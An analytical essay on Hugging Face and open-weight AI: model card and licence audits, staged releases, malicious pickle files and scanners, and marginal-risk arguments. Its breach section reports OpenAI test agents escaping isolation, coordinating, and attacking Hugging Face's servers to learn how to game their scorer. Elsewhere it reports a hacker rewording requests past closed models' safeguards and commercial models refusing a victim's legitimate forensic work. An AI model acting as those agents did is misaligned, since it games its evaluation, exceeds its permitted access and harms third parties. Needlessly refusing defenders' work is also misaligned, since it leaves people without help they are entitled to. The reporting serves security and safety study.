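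Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, which stores each card as a text file in the model's repository and displays it as the model's front page. The company's template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but these are optional, as Chae, Kim and colleagues point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Training software can also create the entire card automatically.

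### What the cards contain

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an early audit, examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 43% had model cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

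Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were missing or very short, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards did not change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by only 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison group. Downloads of the other 16, in the second batch, rose by 29.0%, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

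The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the comparison models too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that publishers gain users by documenting their models. It also didn't measure whether anyone used a model more carefully after reading its card.

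Cards have since become more common, but few of them describe risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 cards from July 2024 and found sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar subjects in 64,116 of them. In 52,983 of these, the publisher had left the template's request for information unanswered. Only 9,668 cards, or 2.1% of the total, contained substantial information about risks. Those cards mostly covered bias and technical faults, with little on fraud and manipulation, which are common among real incidents.

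Other audits give very different figures, largely because they count different things. Chae and colleagues looked for safety-related words in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used software to extract a standard list of facts about each model.

| Models examined | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
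| 32,111 with cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| 461,181 with cards, July 2024 | A section on risks or a related subject | 13.9% |
| The same 461,181 | Substantial information about risks | 2.1% |
| The 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | At least one safety-related word | 75.2% |
| About 98,000, published July 2026 | An entry for safety risks | 9.8% |

The 75.2% figure is the least informative of these, because a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" counts as much as a month of testing. The 9.8% figure may be too low, since the same software found no entry for intended use in any model, although many model cards describe intended use.

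Two studies of what model cards contain support the less flattering figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65% of 100 Hugging Face cards mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined recommended example cards and found that nearly all discussed bias and performance limits but lacked a full risk assessment. Only one reported an audit.

Popularity doesn't seem to make publishers of leading models more careful. Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related words in its card. The developer made much more difference to what cards said. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety-related words, while cards for Qwen models used few, which is unfortunate because most new derived language models start from Qwen.

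Documentation also gets thinner as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was, on average, about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Readers therefore tend to learn less about a model the more it has changed since its original developer tested it.

Developers have become less open about training data too. Among the 2,875 heavily downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues studied closely, those whose training data was both described and available accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but only 39.8% in 2025. The share for models whose developers disclosed nothing about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Part of the change probably reflects a shift in downloads from small classifiers trained on well-known public datasets to large text and image generators. Either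 way, users know less about what went into the models they run.

### Licences that restrict use

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets people use, change and republish a model for any purpose if they keep the licence text and copyright notice. A use-restricted licence adds a list of forbidden purposes. Hugging Face helped popularise these licences through BigScience, a research collaboration it organised. In 2022 BigScience released the language model BLOOM under a "responsible AI licence", which forbade uses such as giving medical advice and spreading false information to harm people. Stable Diffusion, Llama and Gemma also came with lists of forbidden uses.

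The restrictions are supposed to apply to derived models too. The Gemma licence that Laufer and colleagues describe forbids making pornography, among other things, and anyone who passes on Gemma or a model derived from it must include a copy of the terms. If one person fine-tunes Gemma and a second person quantizes the result, both have to pass on Google's terms. But if the first person labels the fine-tuned model "MIT", a licence that doesn't restrict use, the second may never learn of Google's restrictions.

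Most popular models have no use restrictions. Chae and colleagues found a use policy for 21.2% of the top 500 models, while 61.4% had permissive licences. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models under licences with an acceptable use policy accounted for 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in 2025. Models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% of downloads in 2025.

Some restrictions are also easy to miss. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Most Qwen models in their sample used Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without the policy's restrictions, so the policy may have little legal force.

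### Licence drift

Models often don't keep the licence terms of the model they were derived from. Laufer and colleagues traced family trees of models and found that when licences changed, they tended to go from restrictive to permissive. When Gemma's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. The uploaders had openly named the parent model, so many of them probably didn't know about its terms or didn't think they mattered.

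Programmers who build models into software drop licence restrictions even more often. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models to about 136,000 GitHub projects whose code loaded them. They judged that 35.5% of the links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. In most of these cases, a project with a permissive licence used a model with a use-restricted one. Only 0.4% of projects using such models kept a licence of the same type.

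The 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a violation. Under two older sets of rules, which largely ignore AI licences, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links counted as violations. A project can also release its own code under MIT and have the user's computer download the model separately from Hugging Face. The project hasn't republished the weights, so it may not have broken the model's licence, but a person who runs the software may never see the terms.

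People often ignore much simpler conditions as well. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels, whose licences ask for little more than a copy of the text and a copyright notice. Of these models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text and only 3.2% had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study. If publishers on Hugging Face rarely include a page of standard text, they are unlikely to pass on a list of forbidden uses reliably.

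### Who could enforce a licence

The developer has the clearest interest in enforcing a licence but a weak legal position. A licence gives permission to copy something protected by copyright, and Chae and colleagues explain that weights may not be protected, because copyright requires a human author. The developer could instead argue that the user broke a contract, but would have to show that the user agreed to it, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. Gating helps because a user who clicked to accept Llama's terms has plainly agreed to them, but it doesn't bind someone who downloaded a redistributor's copy without a form. The developer also usually cannot see what either user does with the model.

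Developers have sometimes acted against copying, as in 2023, when Meta had GitHub remove a tool for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights. It is much harder to find cases where they acted against forbidden uses. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, which Meta's policy prohibited. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but had few practical ways to stop it. No court appears to have decided whether the use restrictions in a model licence are binding.

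Hugging Face could at least enforce accurate labels. It knows which parent model an uploader has declared and the parent's licence, so it could stop someone from labelling a Gemma derivative "MIT". The 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues included a prototype that suggested a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, so most of these conflicts seem to be correctable mistakes. Accurate labels would inform people who want to follow the rules, but they wouldn't stop a fraudster.

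### GPT-2: nine months in four steps

A developer can also show care by releasing a model gradually. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse, so it first published only a much smaller version.

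| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights |
| May | 355 million weights |
| 20 August | 774 million weights |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion weights |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse of the GPT-2 versions that were already public and gave outside researchers access to larger ones. Researchers at Cornell found that readers gave text from the largest model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

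Two researchers from Brown University had already trained and released their own version of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's delay had therefore kept such a model from the public for about six months. This gave researchers time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not control how quickly others copied its methods.

Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of misuse could mean that the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Gradual release works best when people can predict what large versions can do by testing small ones. The credibility scores suggest that this was possible for fake news, but a large model can have a skill that smaller ones lack completely.

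OpenAI did not keep up the practice. It released GPT-3 in 2020 only as a service and did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks for selected partners

Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3 by user rather than by model size. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai, which announced the model on 14 August 2026, would publish the weights about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected partners would get access first, and Z.ai said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before.

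Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with an annual turnover of more than $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. This makes it slightly stricter than the MIT licence Z.ai used for GLM-5.2.

The delay gave Z.ai time for further safety work and gave its partners a short head start. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai also warned users in the model card, where a section on hacking describes how these skills grew faster than expected, especially in the later stages of an attack. This helps readers much more than a general warning about harmful content.

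But Z.ai announced the approximate release date before it had finished the assessments, which suggests that it was deciding how to release the weights rather than whether to. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence while the main model's weights were still unavailable. Anthropic later used Flash to turn a known Chrome bug into a working exploit, so the precautions for the larger model did not cover a smaller one that could also help attackers.

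Z.ai's identity checks on its own service could not protect the published weights either, and by early October somebody had uploaded the "offensive cyber" version that Hugging Face later removed. Two weeks is too short for most organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, though it might be enough for a browser maker to fix a bug that a partner had found.

### Openness and care

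On model hubs, openness is a much stronger custom than care. People share models readily and often drop restrictions when they modify a model. Staged release is still unusual, and none of the ten technical reports that Casper and colleagues read mentioned it.

In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 Hugging Face discussions by topic. Access and licensing came up 137 times, often because people found Llama's approval process frustrating, while bias and moderation came up four times. These counts overstate how much more people care about access, because someone waiting for approval has an immediate reason to post. But they do mean that a publisher who adds an access form will hear complaints, while one who leaves out a risk assessment probably won't.

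It would be unfair to judge Hugging Face only by its millions of empty model cards, because many belong to student exercises or small classifiers that are unlikely to hurt anyone. Writing a long risk assessment for each of these would waste people's time. Missing documentation matters much more for capable models with many users.

Hugging Face could make the risk section compulsory, but publishers might fill it with standard phrases. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report test results, warns that developers may present a complete form as proof of a good evaluation. A narrower rule would be harder to satisfy with empty text. Hugging Face could apply it to the few thousand models that account for about half of all downloads, asking which safety tests the publisher ran, on which version and with what results, and displaying "none" if there were no tests.

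## The hub as a shared point of failure and a resource for defenders

Users can't tell from even a careful model card whether a model's files are safe to open. Some model files contain code as well as weights, and a malicious one can steal passwords from the computer that loads it. Because so many people get their models from Hugging Face, it can do a lot to protect them from such files, but a break-in there could also affect all of them. In July 2026, an outside party's AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

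### Files that run code

Pickle files can run instructions as they load because each one is a list of steps for rebuilding a saved object. Most steps are routine, such as creating a list and putting numbers in it. But a step can also call almost any function on the computer, because rebuilding some complicated objects requires calling a function. An attacker can use such a step to call a harmful function.

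According to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), security researchers have warned about the risks of pickle files since 2011. The format spread anyway because it was convenient and PyTorch used it. Malicious pickle models on Hugging Face have stolen credentials and given attackers remote control of computers. Digregorio and colleagues cite research that found 91 malicious models on the hub in three months. Although these are a tiny fraction of the hub's models, loading just one is enough to expose a user to an attack.

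In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that holds only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. Loading such a file copies numbers into memory, so the file has no instructions for an attacker to tamper with. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure. However, the weights still need code that describes the network. This code usually comes from a trusted library such as Transformers, but a user who uses code from an unknown publisher again risks running malicious code.

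### How far the safer format has spread

Three studies measured how many models still use the riskier formats. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted individual files. Kellas and colleagues and *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted popular repositories, meaning those with about 1,000 or more downloads a month.

| What the researchers examined | What they counted | Share |
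|---|---|---|
| 22,834 model files, 2024 | Files in any format they considered unsafe | 59% |
| 16,661 popular repositories, March 2025 | Repositories containing pickle | 44.9% |
| 10,023 popular repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 | Repositories containing pickle | 9.3% |

The fall is partly due to different methods. The 59% includes formats such as ONNX, for which Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks. The 9.3% covers only new repositories, so it shows that most publishers now choose safer formats but does not count the old files still on the hub. Some of the new pickle models are very popular, including one from OpenAI that had 7.2 million downloads a month.

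Repositories containing pickle files had more than 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users probably got the safer file. The other 400 million or so were from repositories with only pickle. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts pickle files to safetensors, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises checking that a model still performs as well after conversion.

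PyTorch now also protects people who load pickle files. By default, it allows only steps on a short approved list. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories had a file that PyTorch would reject under this default, and some libraries turn the restriction off to keep their models working. The researchers built a tool, PickleBall, that works out which steps each library's models need and blocks the rest. In a test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. If one harmless model in five fails to load, many users will be tempted to switch the protection off.

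### What the scanners catch

Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face had documented scanning for malicious files. With the company's permission, they tested its scanners by uploading working attacks on Keras and Skops, two tools that can save and load models. The attacks used flaws that had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face had introduced Skops as a secure way to share models, but none of its scanners could read the Skops format, and it labelled both attacks in that format "Safe". It also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

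A label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate for the Skops files. This matters because 39 of the 53 practitioners surveyed by the same researchers said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with such scanners.

False alarms are a bigger problem for pickle files. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories and found 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They also ran PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177 of them (25%). If 10 files in 10,000 were malicious, a scanner with that error rate would raise about 2,500 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

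Qin and colleagues' own scanner examines how a file uses each function as well as which functions it calls. In testing, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, a rate that would cut the false alarms in that example to about 70. Attackers who know how the scanner works may still evade it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) proposes watching what a model does while it runs, which should be harder to disguise. Its researchers found four real malware samples and reported them to Hugging Face.

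Users also need to know who published a file. In May 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's reached Hugging Face's trending list before anyone found the malware in it (Daily Security Review, *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*). Abandoned account names create a similar risk. If a publisher deletes its account and a stranger later takes the name, software that still requests the old address could receive the stranger's files. A hub can prevent this by never reissuing a name.

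### The July 2026 breach

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but some reached both.

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. The agents began looking for ways to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material.

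| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The first of the attack's actions that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | The agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach with its own test and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public |
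| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the independent investigators publish their reports |

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face and OpenAI initially described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

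Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The daily totals peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the total is a better measure of the agents' speed than of the damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline, said that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

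OpenAI's technical report says the agents still ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers that process datasets, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. The only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, according to the part of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also read some records of search queries.

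Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model, dataset or Space. The agents had gained permission to change some of the company's code. OpenAI says they proposed a change to one private repository, but the change never became part of any released software. Hugging Face also checked that its published software packages matched the expected versions.

The finding about public models comes mainly from Hugging Face, which has an interest in reassuring its users. The company hired outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI's account of the agents' actions doesn't contradict the finding. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour, so their work doesn't independently confirm the state of Hugging Face's files.

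Both companies missed chances to act sooner. Several of Hugging Face's security systems had detected signs of the attack, but its staff did not connect them quickly enough. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes, even at weekends. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity from an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

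### Investigating with GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's staff used AI to read the thousands of recorded actions. They first sent the records to closed models through commercial services, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The records were full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a victim investigating an attack from someone planning one. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

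The staff switched to Nvidia's quantized copy of GLM-5.2, which they ran on Hugging Face's own machines. The model helped them decode most of the commands that the agents had disguised. noze reports that a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that the staff found after decoding the records. Hugging Face needed to find these secrets to know which passwords and keys to replace. The company says the AI analysis took hours instead of days.

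Because the model ran locally, no outside company could refuse the work, and the records, which contained credentials, never left Hugging Face. Nobody could have known it at the time, but sending the records to OpenAI would also have given the evidence to the company whose models had carried out the attack.

These benefits came from Z.ai's decision to publish the weights. Hugging Face could have downloaded them from any other site, although having Nvidia's smaller copy on the hub probably saved some work.

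This is only one case, and Hugging Face is an unusual victim, with plenty of computing power and staff who know how to run large models. GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 GB even at four bits per weight, so a hospital would probably have to use a much smaller model or rent machines, which would put its records on somebody else's computers. Nobody compared GLM-5.2's analysis with that of a closed model with fewer restrictions, so the case shows only that GLM-5.2 was available and good enough.

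Vetted access to a closed model might also have worked. PromptArmor notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the breach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider's real problem was that it could not verify who was asking or where the records came from, and that with proof of both it could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined, a non-profit, is promoting its own technology for such checks, but its diagnosis fits Hugging Face's account.

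Approval would have solved only part of the problem. PromptArmor points out that these programmes often cover only some of a company's models, and Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive records outside its own systems. It would also have needed to get approval before the attack, since an application could take too long once intruders were inside.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test hosted models on real attack records before they need them and to keep an open-weight model as an alternative. Hugging Face gives similar advice and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A team that takes this advice should download the open-weight model beforehand, in case the hub is unavailable when the team needs it.

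### What it means to depend on one hub

When most people get their models from one place, a single improvement there can protect nearly all of them. Many people who have never heard of pickle now download safetensors files because Hugging Face promoted the format and publishers adopted it. Such a change would be much harder to make on PyTorch Hub, because its models are scattered across GitHub. Dividing users among several hubs would therefore not necessarily make them safer.

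But a central hub can also let an attacker reach a huge number of computers. The search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, averaged about 7 million downloads a day in the first seven months of 2026. If an intruder replaced its files for two days, computers would request them about 15 million times. Automatic requests inflate that figure, but the number of victims could still be very large. A file in the safetensors format could not run the intruder's code, but altered weights could give the model a backdoor.

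Hugging Face also has to open strangers' uploaded datasets itself so that people can preview and search them, and the July intrusion began in that part of its systems. So Hugging Face, or Nvidia if its purchase of the company goes through, has to protect its own servers from the same kind of danger that the hub's scanners check for on users' behalf.

Users can depend less on the hub by keeping copies of the models they need and recording a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file is altered even slightly. Developers could help by publishing checksums on their own websites. An intruder who replaced a model on Hugging Face would then also have to break into the developer's site to hide the change from anyone who checked.

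## Whether open release adds risk

Supporters of open release have a strong example in Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach, and critics have one in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Neither example shows whether publishing weights makes people safer overall, because that depends on what attackers and defenders could have done without those weights.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

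*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating a release's marginal risk. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how. The next two steps are to describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk compared with older tools or closed models. The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could adapt, and the last is to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

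The researchers applied these steps to sexual deepfakes and to the automated search for software flaws:

| Step | Sexual deepfakes | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | People make sexual images of public figures or people they know | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack |
| 2. Risk without open models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images | Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws |
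| 3. Existing defences | Platforms take down known images | Companies use layers of security and reward people who report flaws |
| 4. Added risk | Considerable, with real victims | Low, with no known case of attackers using open models this way |
| 5. Ease of defending | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop | Easier, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws |
| 6. Main assumption | People will go on misusing models that are already public | Defenders will keep better tools than attackers, and use them |

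The answers differ mainly because of steps 4 and 5. Photoshop takes skill, but anyone can use an image generator that somebody else has fine-tuned on a particular woman's face. The developer of a closed image generator can also block such requests, whereas users of an open one can easily get around its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues thought that it was too late to stop general image generators from spreading, but that a crackdown on models made for sexual images was feasible and justified. Hubs are well placed to do this because they have hosted thousands of these models.

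The conclusion about software flaws is out of date, because open-weight models can now build working attacks and trail the best closed models by only a few months. Defenders therefore have better tools than attackers who use open models for a few months at most, and only if a closed developer gives them access.

But step 4 also requires a comparison with what criminals can do using closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models' safeguards flagged ten violations. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and insisted that the work was authorised. An open-weight model would have helped this attacker little, except that no developer would have had records of the activity or an account to close.

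Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found that six of them were incomplete. Those six studies had not shown how much open models added to the risks, though this doesn't mean the risks were small. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

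Even a complete analysis would not be enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model. The six steps leave out the benefits of release, such as research and competition, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The choice of baseline

An estimate of marginal risk can change completely depending on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines, and developers often don't specify which one they use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

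OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show how much the apparent risk of a release can depend on whether the baseline is pre-AI or post-AI. On a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about equally well, so gpt-oss added almost nothing against a post-AI baseline. But the best models on the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the same release could look serious against a pre-AI baseline, at least if good test answers translate into help in a laboratory.

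Small increases in risk can add up, as OpenAI researchers warned. If each new release raised the number of successful attacks by 5%, ten releases would raise it by about 63%, because the increases compound. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends deciding how much total risk is tolerable before measuring marginal risk.

Companies can make a similar mistake when they judge their safeguards against their rivals'. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that a company may relax its precautions because others already have, assuming that total risk will stay the same. But total risk rises for accidents such as bad health advice, because the number of accidents grows with the number of people using the less careful product.

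Each baseline suits a different decision. A single developer needs to know what difference its own release would make, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already easy to download. A government that could restrict all such releases needs to know their combined effect. Much of the argument over open weights comes from people using the answer to one question as if it answered the other.

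### Releases that nobody can undo

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the best-known case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 were probably not capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", because a developer cannot take back a published model after discovering a serious problem.

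Seger and colleagues disagree with the comparison that supporters often make between open weights and open-source software, where publishing the code helps people find and repair bugs. Attackers can often find a software bug without the source code, so publishing it helps them little. A patch usually fixes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Publishing an AI model gives attackers much more than they had. Developers may not know what causes a failure, and retraining may only make it rarer. Users also have reasons to refuse a safer version. For example, someone who uses an image generator for nude art will keep the old version if the update blocks nudity.

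Publishing one model can weaken the safeguards of others. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to calculate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. An estimate of marginal risk that covered only misuse of Vicuna and Llama 2 would have left out this risk.

Seger and colleagues called their conclusion about the balance between attack and defence tentative, because it varies with the model and the use. They wanted developers to test what people could do with a model after fine-tuning it, and to consider staged release or supervised access for researchers instead of publishing it. They also thought governments would have to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough.

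Because an open release is irreversible, delaying it is worthwhile when somebody uses the time to learn about the risk. As an invented example, suppose a release would bring benefits worth $1 billion but has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Its expected value is $1 billion minus $500 million, or $500 million. Now suppose the developer could wait three months, at a cost of $100 million in lost benefits, for a test that would reliably reveal the danger. There is a 95% chance that the model passes and brings $900 million, so waiting is worth $855 million. If the test would reveal nothing, the expected harm stays the same and waiting is worth only $400 million.

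Some risks appear only after release, when the weights can no longer be kept private. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that society would still have time to act, because people resist preparing for a disaster but react strongly to the first small one. If criminals used open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, he expects that governments would quickly ban such models, long before hacking made the internet unusable. He also argues that AI would make a biological attack twice as deadly before it made one a thousand times as deadly, and that an anthrax attack that killed two people would be enough to cause alarm.

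Alexander admits a weakness in this argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempt while AI help is still modest, and the first warning could then be a catastrophe. A ban would also stop only new releases, leaving the models that prompted it on people's computers. The argument therefore works only if the models already public when the warning comes can't cause a much bigger disaster. That seems a reasonable bet for most hacking, where defenders can repair their systems, but a much riskier one for pandemics.

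### What a hub adds to published weights

The leak of the first LLaMA in March 2023 showed that a determined group hardly needs a hub to obtain a model. Somebody shared the weights as a torrent, without the consent of Meta or any hub. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Seger and colleagues predicted frequent leaks because the weights of most models took up less than 256 GB. The largest open-weight models are now several times that size, but they still fit on one hard drive.

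The weights first spread by torrent, without a hub, but the torrent had drawbacks that a hub removes. Downloaders had to hear about the link, trust a stranger's files, which were in the risky pickle format, and work out how to run them. Users soon uploaded converted copies to Hugging Face, where other people could load them with the usual line of code.

| What a hub adds | Who gains most from it | What they could do without it |
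|---|---|---|
| Search, labels and download counts | People who don't know which model they need | Ask for links on forums or in chat groups |
| Known accounts and malware scans | People who cannot check a file themselves | Download from the developer, or take a risk |
| Copies already quantized for home computers | People with ordinary laptops | Download the full weights and convert them |
| Free computing in Spaces | People with no suitable computer | Pay another service or find another free one |

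A skilled hacking group gains the least from a model hub's conveniences, because it knows which model it wants, can rent the hardware and could remove the model's refusals itself. A teenager who wants to undress a classmate in a photograph gains a lot, because a Hugging Face Space supplies the model, the computer and the instructions on one page. The hub therefore probably contributes more to sexual deepfakes than to sophisticated cyberattacks. The same conveniences also help many people with good purposes who have little money or skill, including students and small research groups.

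If Hugging Face closed tomorrow, famous models would probably remain widely available. Their developers could host them, and enough people have copies to keep torrents running. Obscure files would be more likely to disappear, because a torrent stops working when nobody is sharing it. These files include many deepfake models of minor celebrities, but also the misaligned models and interpretability tools that a few dozen researchers use.

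Some of this traffic would move elsewhere, as it did after Civitai banned models of real people. But most of those models apparently did not move to Hugging Face, so a ban on one hub can remove much of the supply even when another hub is open. If every large hub closed, the remaining files would circulate in places without moderators, scans or labels linking a copy to the original model. Removing particular models and Spaces instead would avoid much of that problem.

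### The positions of 2026 and the interests behind them

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026, was the most prominent statement for open release that year. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, says he co-wrote it. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by early August. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*), but Google and OpenAI signed later.

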